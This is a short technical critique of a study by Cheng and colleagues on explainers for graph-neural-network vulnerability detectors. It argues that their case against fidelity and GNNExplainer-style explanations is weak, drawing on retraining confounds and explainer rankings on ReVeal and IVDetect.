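Cheng and colleagues reject both fidelity as a measure and perturbation-based explainers such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, mainly because many of the random deletions that reversed a verdict touched no labelled line. This shows that an explanation can have high fidelity without being relevant to the bug, but not that it is unfaithful to the detector. A gradient method that described the same detector faithfully would highlight the same harmless lines, so the argument gives no reason to prefer GradCAM to GNNExplainer.

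The researchers' other argument is that, after retraining, fidelity fell on ReVeal while coverage of the fixing lines rose. But the two fidelity scores come from different versions of the detector. Blanking the fixing lines also had less effect after retraining, so the retrained ReVeal may be less sensitive to missing nodes, whichever explainer selects them. A random baseline for each version would have tested this, but the retraining results don't include one.

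Comparing explainers on the same detector gives a different result. On the retrained ReVeal, Fidelity+ and coverage of the fixing lines rank the five explainers in the same order, except that DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP tie in coverage. On the retrained IVDetect, the two rankings differ sharply, with DeepLIFT first in fidelity and last in coverage. The two measures can agree when a detector relies on the fixing lines and diverge when it relies on something else, as one would expect if fidelity measured faithfulness reasonably well.

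There are better reasons to distrust fidelity, chiefly that blanking nodes produces graphs unlike any in the training data. This could also explain why some harmless deletions reversed the detector's prediction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test whether the explainers describe the detectors accurately.
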